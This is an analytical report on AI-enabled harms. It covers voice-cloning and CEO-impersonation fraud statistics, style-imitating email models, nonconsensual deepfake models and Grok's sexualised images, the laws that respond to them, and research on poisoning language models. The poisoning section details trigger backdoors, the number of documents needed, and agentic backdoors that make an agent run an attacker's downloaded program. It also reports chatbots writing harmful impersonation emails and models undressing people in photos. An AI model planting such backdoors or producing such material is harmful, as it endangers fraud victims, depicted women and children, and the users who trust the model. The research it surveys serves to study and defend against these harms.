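|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9bn | 22,364 | $893m | $20,700 | $39,900 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65bn | 4,356 | $632m | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05bn | 135 | $30m | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929m | 626 | $19m | $40,100 | $30,400 |

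The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it mentions AI. It uses the label only for tracking and adds it to complaints that already have a crime type. The definition would cover someone who lost their savings to a company that falsely claimed to trade shares with AI, even if every person they dealt with was human. It also covers fake profile pictures and chat messages written by a language model. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the labelled losses, and the FBI's examples of it include chat tools that hold thousands of slightly different conversations and videos of celebrities endorsing a scheme. Calls in the cloned voice of a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million, about 0.6% of the labelled losses.

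Even when a caller did use a cloned voice, the complaint doesn't show that the cloning caused the loss, because there is no record of the same call made in the caller's real voice.

Average losses don't settle the question either. Complaints that mention AI involved about twice the usual loss, partly because so many of them concern investments, where losses are large anyway. The gap is nearly as wide within business email compromise, but that comparison rests on only 135 complaints that mention AI. In confidence and romance fraud, victims who mentioned AI lost about a quarter less than average. Fraudsters may also save their best fakes for the richest targets, and a company that has lost a lot may investigate more thoroughly and so be more likely to find that AI was used.

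The FBI's AI label also misses cases. The FBI says many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may have been involved. A Gallup survey cited in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) found that Americans lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, over three times the FBI's total, and that 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. The 12% also relies on victims' own reports, so it measures what they believed. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't yet show a trend.

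People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of the losses labelled as AI-related and 37% of all losses. Gallup found no difference by age in how often people fell victim to scams of any kind. These findings cast some doubt on the idea that AI fraud is mainly a danger to the old.

### A fake chief executive and a fake kidnapping

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men of a worldwide fraud on companies. The Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September. The United States has asked for their extradition, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

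Prosecutors allege that a group took about $129 million in a scheme that used AI to impersonate chief executives, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report. Over more than a year and a half, the group allegedly approached thousands of companies, usually through their accounting departments. An employee would get an email that seemed to come from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction. In a follow-up phone or video call, the fraudsters used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes their face. The "chief executive" then told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, played by another member of the group, who gave instructions for wiring the money. The group then turned the money into cryptocurrency. The victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California,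 a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida.

The email, the secrecy and the helpful lawyer are old confidence tricks that work without AI, and one defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call". The AI-generated call came in the middle, when a careful employee might have wanted to hear from the boss. It was probably also one of the cheaper parts of the scheme. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, a political consultant paid a magician $150 for a fake message in President Biden's voice, according to Barrington and colleagues. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the prosecutors' statement doesn't name the tools, so it is unclear whether the call was made with an open-weight model or a hosted service.

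The alleged total is more than four times the $30 million that businesses reported to the FBI in 2025 as AI-related email compromise. The comparison is loose because the scheme covered a longer period and had victims abroad. Still, it suggests that companies often report such fraud elsewhere or leave AI out of the complaint. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many companies received a call and how many paid, along with the same figures for a group that used only email.

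An earlier case gives a better clue to what the call adds. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer and several fake colleagues. According to Arshad, the worker had suspected a phishing attempt but put the doubts aside because the people on the call looked and sounded familiar. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, because the same worker distrusted the message alone and then trusted the call. It is one case, reconstructed by someone with a reason to stress how good the fakes were, but it is the most direct evidence here that copying a person can make a failing fraud succeed.

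The fake kidnapping that Arshad describes is harder to interpret. In May, a mother in Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and then played a few words from a woman who was crying, apologising and saying she was scared. "It was my daughter's voice having an absolute panic attack," the mother told a television station. The man ordered her not to speak to anyone and kept her on the phone for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He then told her that her daughter would be at a grocery store, but when the mother couldn't find her there, she rang her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

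A fraudster could easily have made a clone, since four of the six services that Consumer Reports tested in 2025 let its researchers copy a voice from public audio. But the mother's recognition of the voice doesn't prove it was cloned. Panic distorts speech, the clip was short, and the man had already told her whose voice to expect, so an unrelated woman sobbing into a phone might have convinced her. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people lower their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. If so, a clone should raise the chance of success, but a rough resemblance might work nearly as well, in which case a better voice model would add little.

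The caller used a clone of the daughter's voice for a few seconds of the five-hour crime. He also put a lot of effort into isolating the victim, hurrying her and keeping the line busy, which a voice model can't do.

### Copying a writing style

Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) argue in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* that text generators pose a similar threat. They argue that anyone can now train a model to write like a particular person from a small amount of that person's text, and that existing safeguards do little to stop it. They worry about models that imitate the sender of a message, who might be the recipient's colleague or friend, whereas the more familiar worry is about phishing emails tailored to the recipient.

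Panza, a system that fine-tunes an open-weight model on someone's emails, provides evidence of how well a model can copy a writing style. For each real email, a language model writes an instruction that could have produced it, such as a request to invite a friend to a ball game, and the pair becomes one training example. Models trained on about 75 emails matched models trained on hundreds on a measure that counts the word sequences shared by generated and real emails. A second measure, which compares the overall distribution of generated and real text, rose more slowly but reached about 85% of its maximum early on, while the model without fine-tuning scored zero. In a separate test, human judges accepted more than half the emails from models trained on 75 examples as genuine, even though they had reason to be suspicious.

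Fine-tuning a model to copy a person's writing style takes a few hours on a graphics card that costs about $1,200, or can be done free on a Google service if the user compresses the model. Iofinova and colleagues ran a model on a laptop, and it generated a 200-word email in about 20 seconds. Criminals can also train on text that researchers can't ethically use, including private correspondence that hackers have stolen and published.

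To show the danger, Iofinova and colleagues fine-tuned models on the emails of two employees of Enron, the American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. They prompted each model to write an email telling a friend called Drew that the writer had broken a phone and needed money for a new one. The fake "Jeff" was brisk and the fake "Kay" apologetic, which fits the samples of their real writing. But Kay's email also said that she could just about afford a beeper, which would puzzle most recipients today. The model had apparently picked up the period of the emails as well as her style. The Enron emails have long been public and may have been in the underlying model's pretraining data, so two private individuals would have made a harder test.

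Filters also struggle with messages like the request to Drew because people really do break their phones and ask friends for money. When Iofinova and colleagues asked several chatbots for emails that could hurt the supposed sender, such as a confession of theft to a friend, most complied. Claude identified one request as phishing, then wrote a version that replaced the suspicious link with a request for a bank transfer. The models tested were from early 2025 or before, and current ones may behave differently.

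The argument is weakest where it infers successful fraud from successful imitation, because judges in a test decide whether an email looks genuine, while a fraudster needs the recipient to act on it. The share of fakes that passed also needs comparing with the share of real emails the same judges accepted, since suspicious judges reject genuine messages too, as the listeners did with real voices. The two automatic measures compare texts with each other, so a model could do well on both and still write something a close friend would find wrong.

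Fraudsters may not need to imitate a person's writing style closely. The FBI recorded $3.05 billion of losses to business email compromise in 2025, and complaints mentioning AI accounted for 1% of that. Many of these frauds come from an account that the criminal has taken over, so the victim sees a familiar address and earlier messages in the thread, and has reason to trust the sender. A two-line request to pay an invoice today also has little style to copy. Imitation would matter more in a long exchange between people who write to each other often, but there the victim also knows the sender well enough to notice a mistake.

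If style matters, open-weight models probably help imitators more than hosted chatbots do. Two research groups, including Panza's, found that fine-tuned models imitated a person much better than models given writing samples in the prompt. Panza's developers found this even when the prompted model was stronger. This advantage is a drawback of publishing weights, but it may shrink as newer hosted models get better at copying from a few pasted examples.

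### Call-backs and code words

Defences based on listening or reading closely get weaker as models improve, but a call-back doesn't. The person who receives a request for money ends the conversation and contacts the supposed sender through a number they already have. Even a perfect voice clone doesn't give a fraudster control of that phone line. An agreed code word tests what the caller knows, and a model trained on every recording of someone's voice can't produce a word that the person has only said in private.

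Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, advises people to verify an unexpected request through a phone number or app they already trust. Hyun recommends that families agree on a code word. Neither recommendation comes with a measure of how well it works, but the two cases from 2026 show how these defences would work and how they might fail.

In Martinez, one call to the daughter ended the fraud. The mother did not make it for five hours because the man had forbidden her to speak to anyone and kept her busy. A rule that depends on the victim pausing is weakest against a criminal who works by preventing a pause. If the mother had felt able to write a note to another relative, that person could have made the call. A code word would have helped less against a recording of someone crying, because she had no chance to question the voice. If she had demanded the word, the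 man could have refused, or said that her daughter was too frightened to remember it. The family would have had to agree in advance to treat a missing word as proof of a fake, and to stick to that while believing that a life might be at stake.

Companies can apply the call-back rule more easily because they can make it compulsory and give the decision to more than one person. In the alleged $129 million fraud, the victims spoke to a lawyer before paying, but the fake chief executive had chosen the lawyer, so what seemed like verification was part of the fraud. A call-back therefore has to use contact details from the company's own records, never from the message or the call. The rule also has to bind the chief executive, because the fraud relies on an employee's reluctance to question the boss.

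In SIM swapping, criminals persuade a mobile company to transfer someone's number to a new device. A fraudster who did this could answer the call-back in that person's voice, but would need a separate attack for each person impersonated, which removes much of the advantage of a cheap generator. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025, with losses of $17 million.

### Measuring the added harm

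The total harm from a type of fraud is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss. The harm that cloning adds is the difference between that total with clones available and without them:

added harm = *n*₁ · *p*₁ · *L*₁ − *n*₀ · *p*₀ · *L*₀

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *p* is the share of targets who pay, and *L* is the average loss. The subscript 1 marks values with clones, and 0 marks values without them. The FBI's figures for AI-related complaints are at best a partial estimate of the first product.

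Losses from fraud that involves AI can be much larger than the losses AI adds. In a made-up example, fraudsters make 1,000 fake kidnapping calls, and each successful one takes $5,400. If 2% of families pay when an actor cries on the line and 3% pay when the fraudsters use a cloned voice, the calls with clones bring in $162,000. Perfect statistics would include all of that as losses involving AI, but the fraudsters would have taken $108,000 without the clone, so it added only $54,000. Automation could also increase the harm without making each call more successful, for instance if it let the same gang make ten times as many calls, so the success rate alone can understate the harm.

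An experiment could measure *p* directly. Many companies already send their staff simulated phishing emails and count the clicks. If the managers being imitated consented, a company could randomly assign employees to receive an ordinary payment request, one that mentions their current work, or that second request rewritten in their manager's style. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of style, which can't be done with the click rate for a single well-written email. A similar phone trial could compare a clone of the manager's voice with an unfamiliar voice claiming to be the manager's assistant. Researchers couldn't ethically stage fake kidnappings, so the best evidence on fraud against families would come from banks and police, if they recorded failed attempts as well as losses and asked victims what they had heard before they decided to pay.

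The most useful version of the trial would train half the staff in each group to call back. If the cloned voice succeeded more often than the unfamiliar one only among employees who didn't call back, the next voice model would pose little threat to a company that enforced callbacks. The fraud case for withholding such models would then rest mainly on protecting people who have no employer to enforce the rule.

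## Sexual images of real people made with downloadable models

A sexual image of a classmate or a politician can humiliate her even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake, whereas a fraudster who clones a voice needs the listener to believe it. Ding et al. (2026) list psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm to the people in such images, and note that some withdraw from online life for fear of harassment. The usual defence of open publication is also weakest here, since even Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk.

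### Counting the models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the tools people use to make such images. They defined a deepfake model as an image generator adapted to depict an identifiable person. They searched Civitai, a popular site for sharing image generators, and Hugging Face, a larger library of AI models of all kinds.

The researchers collected every model that uploaders to Civitai had tagged "Celebrity". There were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRA adapters. Uploaders also applied the tag to less famous people. More than a thousand of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The models came from 2,804 users. About half of these users had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded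 975.

The tags don't show how many of these models people used for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags off. The most downloaded models are a better hint. Of the top 100, 97 depicted women, and 14 depicted performers in adult films or similar work.

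Hawkins and colleagues then looked more closely at two families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They searched both sites for models with those names and dropped copies and little-used versions. On Civitai they kept only LoRA adapters. They labelled the remaining 15,349 models by hand, using the names and descriptions. If a model was named after a character but depicted the actor, they counted it as a model of the actor, so "Walter White" counted as Bryan Cranston.

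| Base model | Deepfake models on Hugging Face | Deepfake models on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Judging by their names, 96% of these roughly 2,080 deepfake models depicted women. None of the model descriptions that the researchers examined mentioned the depicted person's consent.

Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44% of new Flux adapters on the site depicted a real person. Some users may have switched from Stable Diffusion, but the total number of new celebrity models was also rising, reaching almost 2,400 that month. This suggests that a better open-weight model can add to the problem even when people already have a usable one.

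Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 images of a person to make a deepfake model. A YouTube tutorial advertised that the training took 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, as much as an expensive gaming card has. Hawkins and colleagues reported these figures but didn't test them.

For ethical reasons, the researchers also generated no images, so they couldn't measure how realistic or how sexual the output was. The number of downloads doesn't measure the number of victims either, because one user may download a model and never run it, another may make thousands of pictures from a single download, and several models may depict the same woman. The search also missed all private models, which probably include most models of classmates and former partners. The 15 million downloads are better evidence of demand for images of particular women than of how many women were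 harmed.

### Hosting sites' rules

When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Civitai's rule against sexual depictions applied to pictures on the site, not to what a model could produce elsewhere. An uploader could comply by advertising the model with clothed pictures. Hugging Face's policy was stricter and banned content published without the explicit consent of the people represented. The researchers still found almost 200 deepfake models there and thought the company mostly acted in response to complaints.

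Civitai tightened its rules under pressure from payment processors. It first stopped people earning from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, as reported in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Then, on 22 May 2025, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images based on real people, famous or not, including innocent content. The company said it had to do this to continue talks with payment firms. A blanket rule is probably easier to enforce, because moderators no longer have to guess what a user will do with a model of an actress.

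Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files, and users organised on the chat service Discord to copy as many as they could. By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had traced the copies to Hugging Face through a separate website that listed the deleted models and linked to them. The 5,000 models were about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban probably made the models harder for casual visitors to find, but anyone who knew about the archive could still get thousands.

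A year later, the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested how Hugging Face enforced its policy on Spaces, demonstrations hosted on the site that let visitors run a model in a web browser. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), its researchers identified the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person, and asked for a topless version in six plain words. Seven of the top nine models produced one. Only 3% of the audited Spaces showed any sign of checking the output. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

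These editing models worked from one photograph and a short request, without fine-tuning. Making such an image therefore no longer requires the 20 pictures, the graphics card or the 15 minutes, and anyone with a profile picture is a possible target.

AI Forensics also put its own image-editing Spaces online to see what people would ask for. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, report that 73% of the requests were sexual and that up to 4.5% involved children. People who look for an image editor on Hugging Face are not typical of everyone who edits photographs, but the site has to plan for their requests. Blocking all nudity would also block images of adults who have consented. Bouchaud and Faddoul argue that an automatic check must instead determine whether the explicit output still shows the person in the uploaded photograph.

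### Grok

The largest measured episode involved a hosted model, Grok, which is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI and is built into his social network X. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with a text request. People asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

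The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the volume from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up, that is

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million images in 11 days

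The sample is large enough that chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total far more, since it covers a woman in a bikini as well as a naked one. The centre also estimated that 23,000 images showed children, but that figure is less precise because it rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance could move it by a fifth. The New York Times made its own count and put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

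X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that, at first, people without a subscription could still undress someone in a photograph. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

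Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation of X in January 2026. It can fine the company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October. The European Commission also opened an investigation in January, under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision by 3 December (Vergnolle, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

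### Laws on making, sharing and supplying tools

In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act has made it a crime since 19 May 2025 to publish, or threaten to publish, a sexual image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act doesn't punish someone who makes an image of an adult and keeps it, or someone who supplies the tool, although some states go further.

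The Online Safety Act made sharing these images an offence in England and Wales in January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one, or to ask someone else to, from February 2026. In December 2025 the government promised to outlaw nudification tools, software that undresses people in photographs. British rules now require removal within 48 hours, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of these images.

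The European Union has acted most directly against the tools. Its parliament began pushing for a ban in mid-January because of Grok (Eunews, 2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans supplying an AI system intended to make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A supplier of a general system also breaks the law if users can predictably make such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

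Using a system to make this material is also illegal, but the AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager at home who turns a classmate's photograph into a nude image would therefore probably fall under national criminal law. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such images.

The ban on images of adults also leaves out partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts. It would therefore miss many of the bikini pictures that Grok made of women, even though the Grok episode prompted the ban.

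For open-weight models, a developer's legal risk depends largely on what counts as a significant modification. If training an adapter for 15 minutes counts, the developer of a general image model faces little risk from other people's adapters. The developers of the editing models that AI Forensics tested would have a weaker defense, because nobody had to modify those models. Under the regulation, suppliers should also correct reported misuse, but only by means that are reasonable given how they released the system, and it gives open-source release as an example. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to apply the ban to the misuse of open-weight models, and to "gateway" pages that link to nudification tools next to a particular woman's portrait.

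A search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament linked four men and 46 women, about one in six of the female members, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while 22 members appeared on gateway pages. Many of the other links were leftover search results, some for pages that may never have held an image. The one-in-six figure therefore measures exposure to the trade in sexual deepfakes more than the number of women whose images are circulating.

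Fines under the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small companies, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A nudification site with sales of €1 million would therefore face a fine of at most €70,000. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still reachable from the EU the day after the ban began. That is too soon to judge the law, but it will be hard to enforce because many such sites are small and operate from outside the EU.

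### How far open weights are the cause

People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before image generators existed, though it took some skill. Face-swapping programs later made most of that skill unnecessary. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes open-source face-swapping models and nearly 200 nudification programs that let people without technical knowledge make an image within minutes. Demand for these images is older than Stable Diffusion, but the open publication of models may still be partly responsible for the harm, because many of the face-swapping models were also free to download.

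People can also make sexualised images without open-weight models. Grok generated about 3 million in 11 days, and its users didn't need to install a model or own a graphics card. They could also share the images with an existing audience on X. Nobody knows whether open-weight models produced more or fewer in the same period, because people run them on their own computers and no one counts the output.

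Open weights probably matter a lot to small nudification websites. Google and OpenAI refuse to let their models undress people, so an anonymous business can't easily build on them, but it can run a downloaded model without permission. If no developer had published the weights of a capable image model, would-be abusers would depend more on old face-swapping tools and on whichever large company was least careful, and a regulator could at least find and fine that company.

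Companies can also correct a mistake more easily with a hosted model than with a downloadable one. X restricted Grok's feature, though imperfectly, within 16 days of launching it, and could have switched it off at once. Civitai deleted its models of real people, but within two months thousands of them were back on another site.

This gives developers a reason to hesitate before releasing new models, though it is not a strong case for trying to recall those already in circulation. People had been adapting Stable Diffusion for two years when Flux was released, and uploads of models depicting celebrities still jumped. A new model that only makes slightly sharper pictures may add little risk, but one that needs a single photograph of a person, when older models needed 20, makes many more people possible targets.

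## How many planted documents does it take to corrupt a language model?

Researchers used to measure data poisoning by the percentage of the training data that an attacker controls. By that measure, large models looked safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would need more poison to reach the same percentage. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for example, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, that is a billion tokens of poison, about as much text as 8,000 novels.

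Zhang and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and tried four attacks. Three used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or answer harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model prefer one product to another or get a fact wrong. They then put the models through post-training, which turns a raw language model into a helpful and harmless chatbot. Every attack still had a measurable effect afterwards, except the one meant to make the model answer harmful requests. The gibberish attack survived even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the data.

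Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, had already shown that an attacker could cheaply gain control of a useful share of a training dataset. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. Someone who buys an expired domain on the list can therefore change what later developers receive. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets for $60 a year.

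Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and developers train on those copies. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy even if a volunteer soon reverses it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across editions in other languages, though editing limits and bans would probably prevent an attack on that scale.

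The researchers altered only their own copy of a dataset of 400 million images. They replaced 1,000 pictures in it, and the model they trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain method in a real attack and found none.

### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, which gave the largest models more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned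 documents through the data and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

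The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's, but the smaller share did not protect the larger model.

The lowest poisoning rate that Zhang and colleagues tested in their earlier study, 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, amounts to a million tokens, only about two and a half times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

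The likely reason is that the trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so even billions of clean sentences give the model almost no evidence against the backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the planted documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. On eight standard tests, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

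Fine-tuning needed even fewer examples. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. The researchers fitted a curve to these runs:

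success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, a dataset of 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations could fit the data about as well. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90, depending on how strongly each example changed the model.

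Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with a bird name that went out of use long ago. The model then answered Michael's general questions in a 19th-century manner only 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users.

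Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples help by providing a contrast. If every request about birds comes from Michael, the training data doesn't show whether the old-fashioned style belongs to birds or to Michael, and examples from other users make this clear. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, since a second model trained on 100 of them instead of 600 showed the old-fashioned persona only 7.7% of the time.

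The fixed number doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality roughly followed a power law:

loss of quality ≈ *C* · *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. This kind of damage does depend on the percentage of poisoned data. In January 2026, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to sabotage AI models by feeding corrupted data to companies' web crawlers. If its organisers want models to get worse overall, a few hundred documents won't be enough.

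### Harder behaviours and later training

Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy and of little use to a criminal. Anthropic, some of whose staff worked on the study by Souly and colleagues, says it is unclear whether the fixed number of planted documents holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models. The study also didn't show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training.

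The researchers' own tests suggest that a backdoor might not survive further training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. When the researchers put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually removed the backdoor almost completely. They also trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, and 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. This last remedy requires knowing roughly what the backdoor does. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but they have no reason to train against a behaviour nobody has thought of.

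*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result without a targeted remedy. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 training examples about refusals (2%) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. The next stage of training, on clean pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated the backdoor.

A more serious backdoor has since survived a full course of clean post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and starts it. The attacker could change that program at any time, even long after training.

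The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an employee's ordinary request. They gave each agent 32 tries at each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any try produced the command. For the largest model, the success rate after all post-training was 92.7% with the file path and 10.5% with the punctuation. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on normal tasks.

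Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path as the trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the mid-sized one. All three models were trained on the same amount of text and poisoned data, so the difference came from model size.

These results took about 500,000 short documents, far more than 250, with the poison making up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the punctuation as the trigger, and the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at 0.1%. Those 2,500 documents contained roughly as many tokens as the 250 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't test the file path, the stronger trigger, at low rates. Still, it suggests that getting a harmful action to work reliably after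 post-training takes much more poison than producing gibberish. Even a low success rate could matter for a widely used agent, because the attacker needs only one success on a valuable machine.

### Getting planted text into the training data

All these researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but a real attacker would have to get it past the developer. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, because someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could add more poison by making that page longer.

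Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get text in through the comment sections of other people's websites. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting through three stages:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

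In the first stage, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free web archive that supplies most of the text in many training datasets. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

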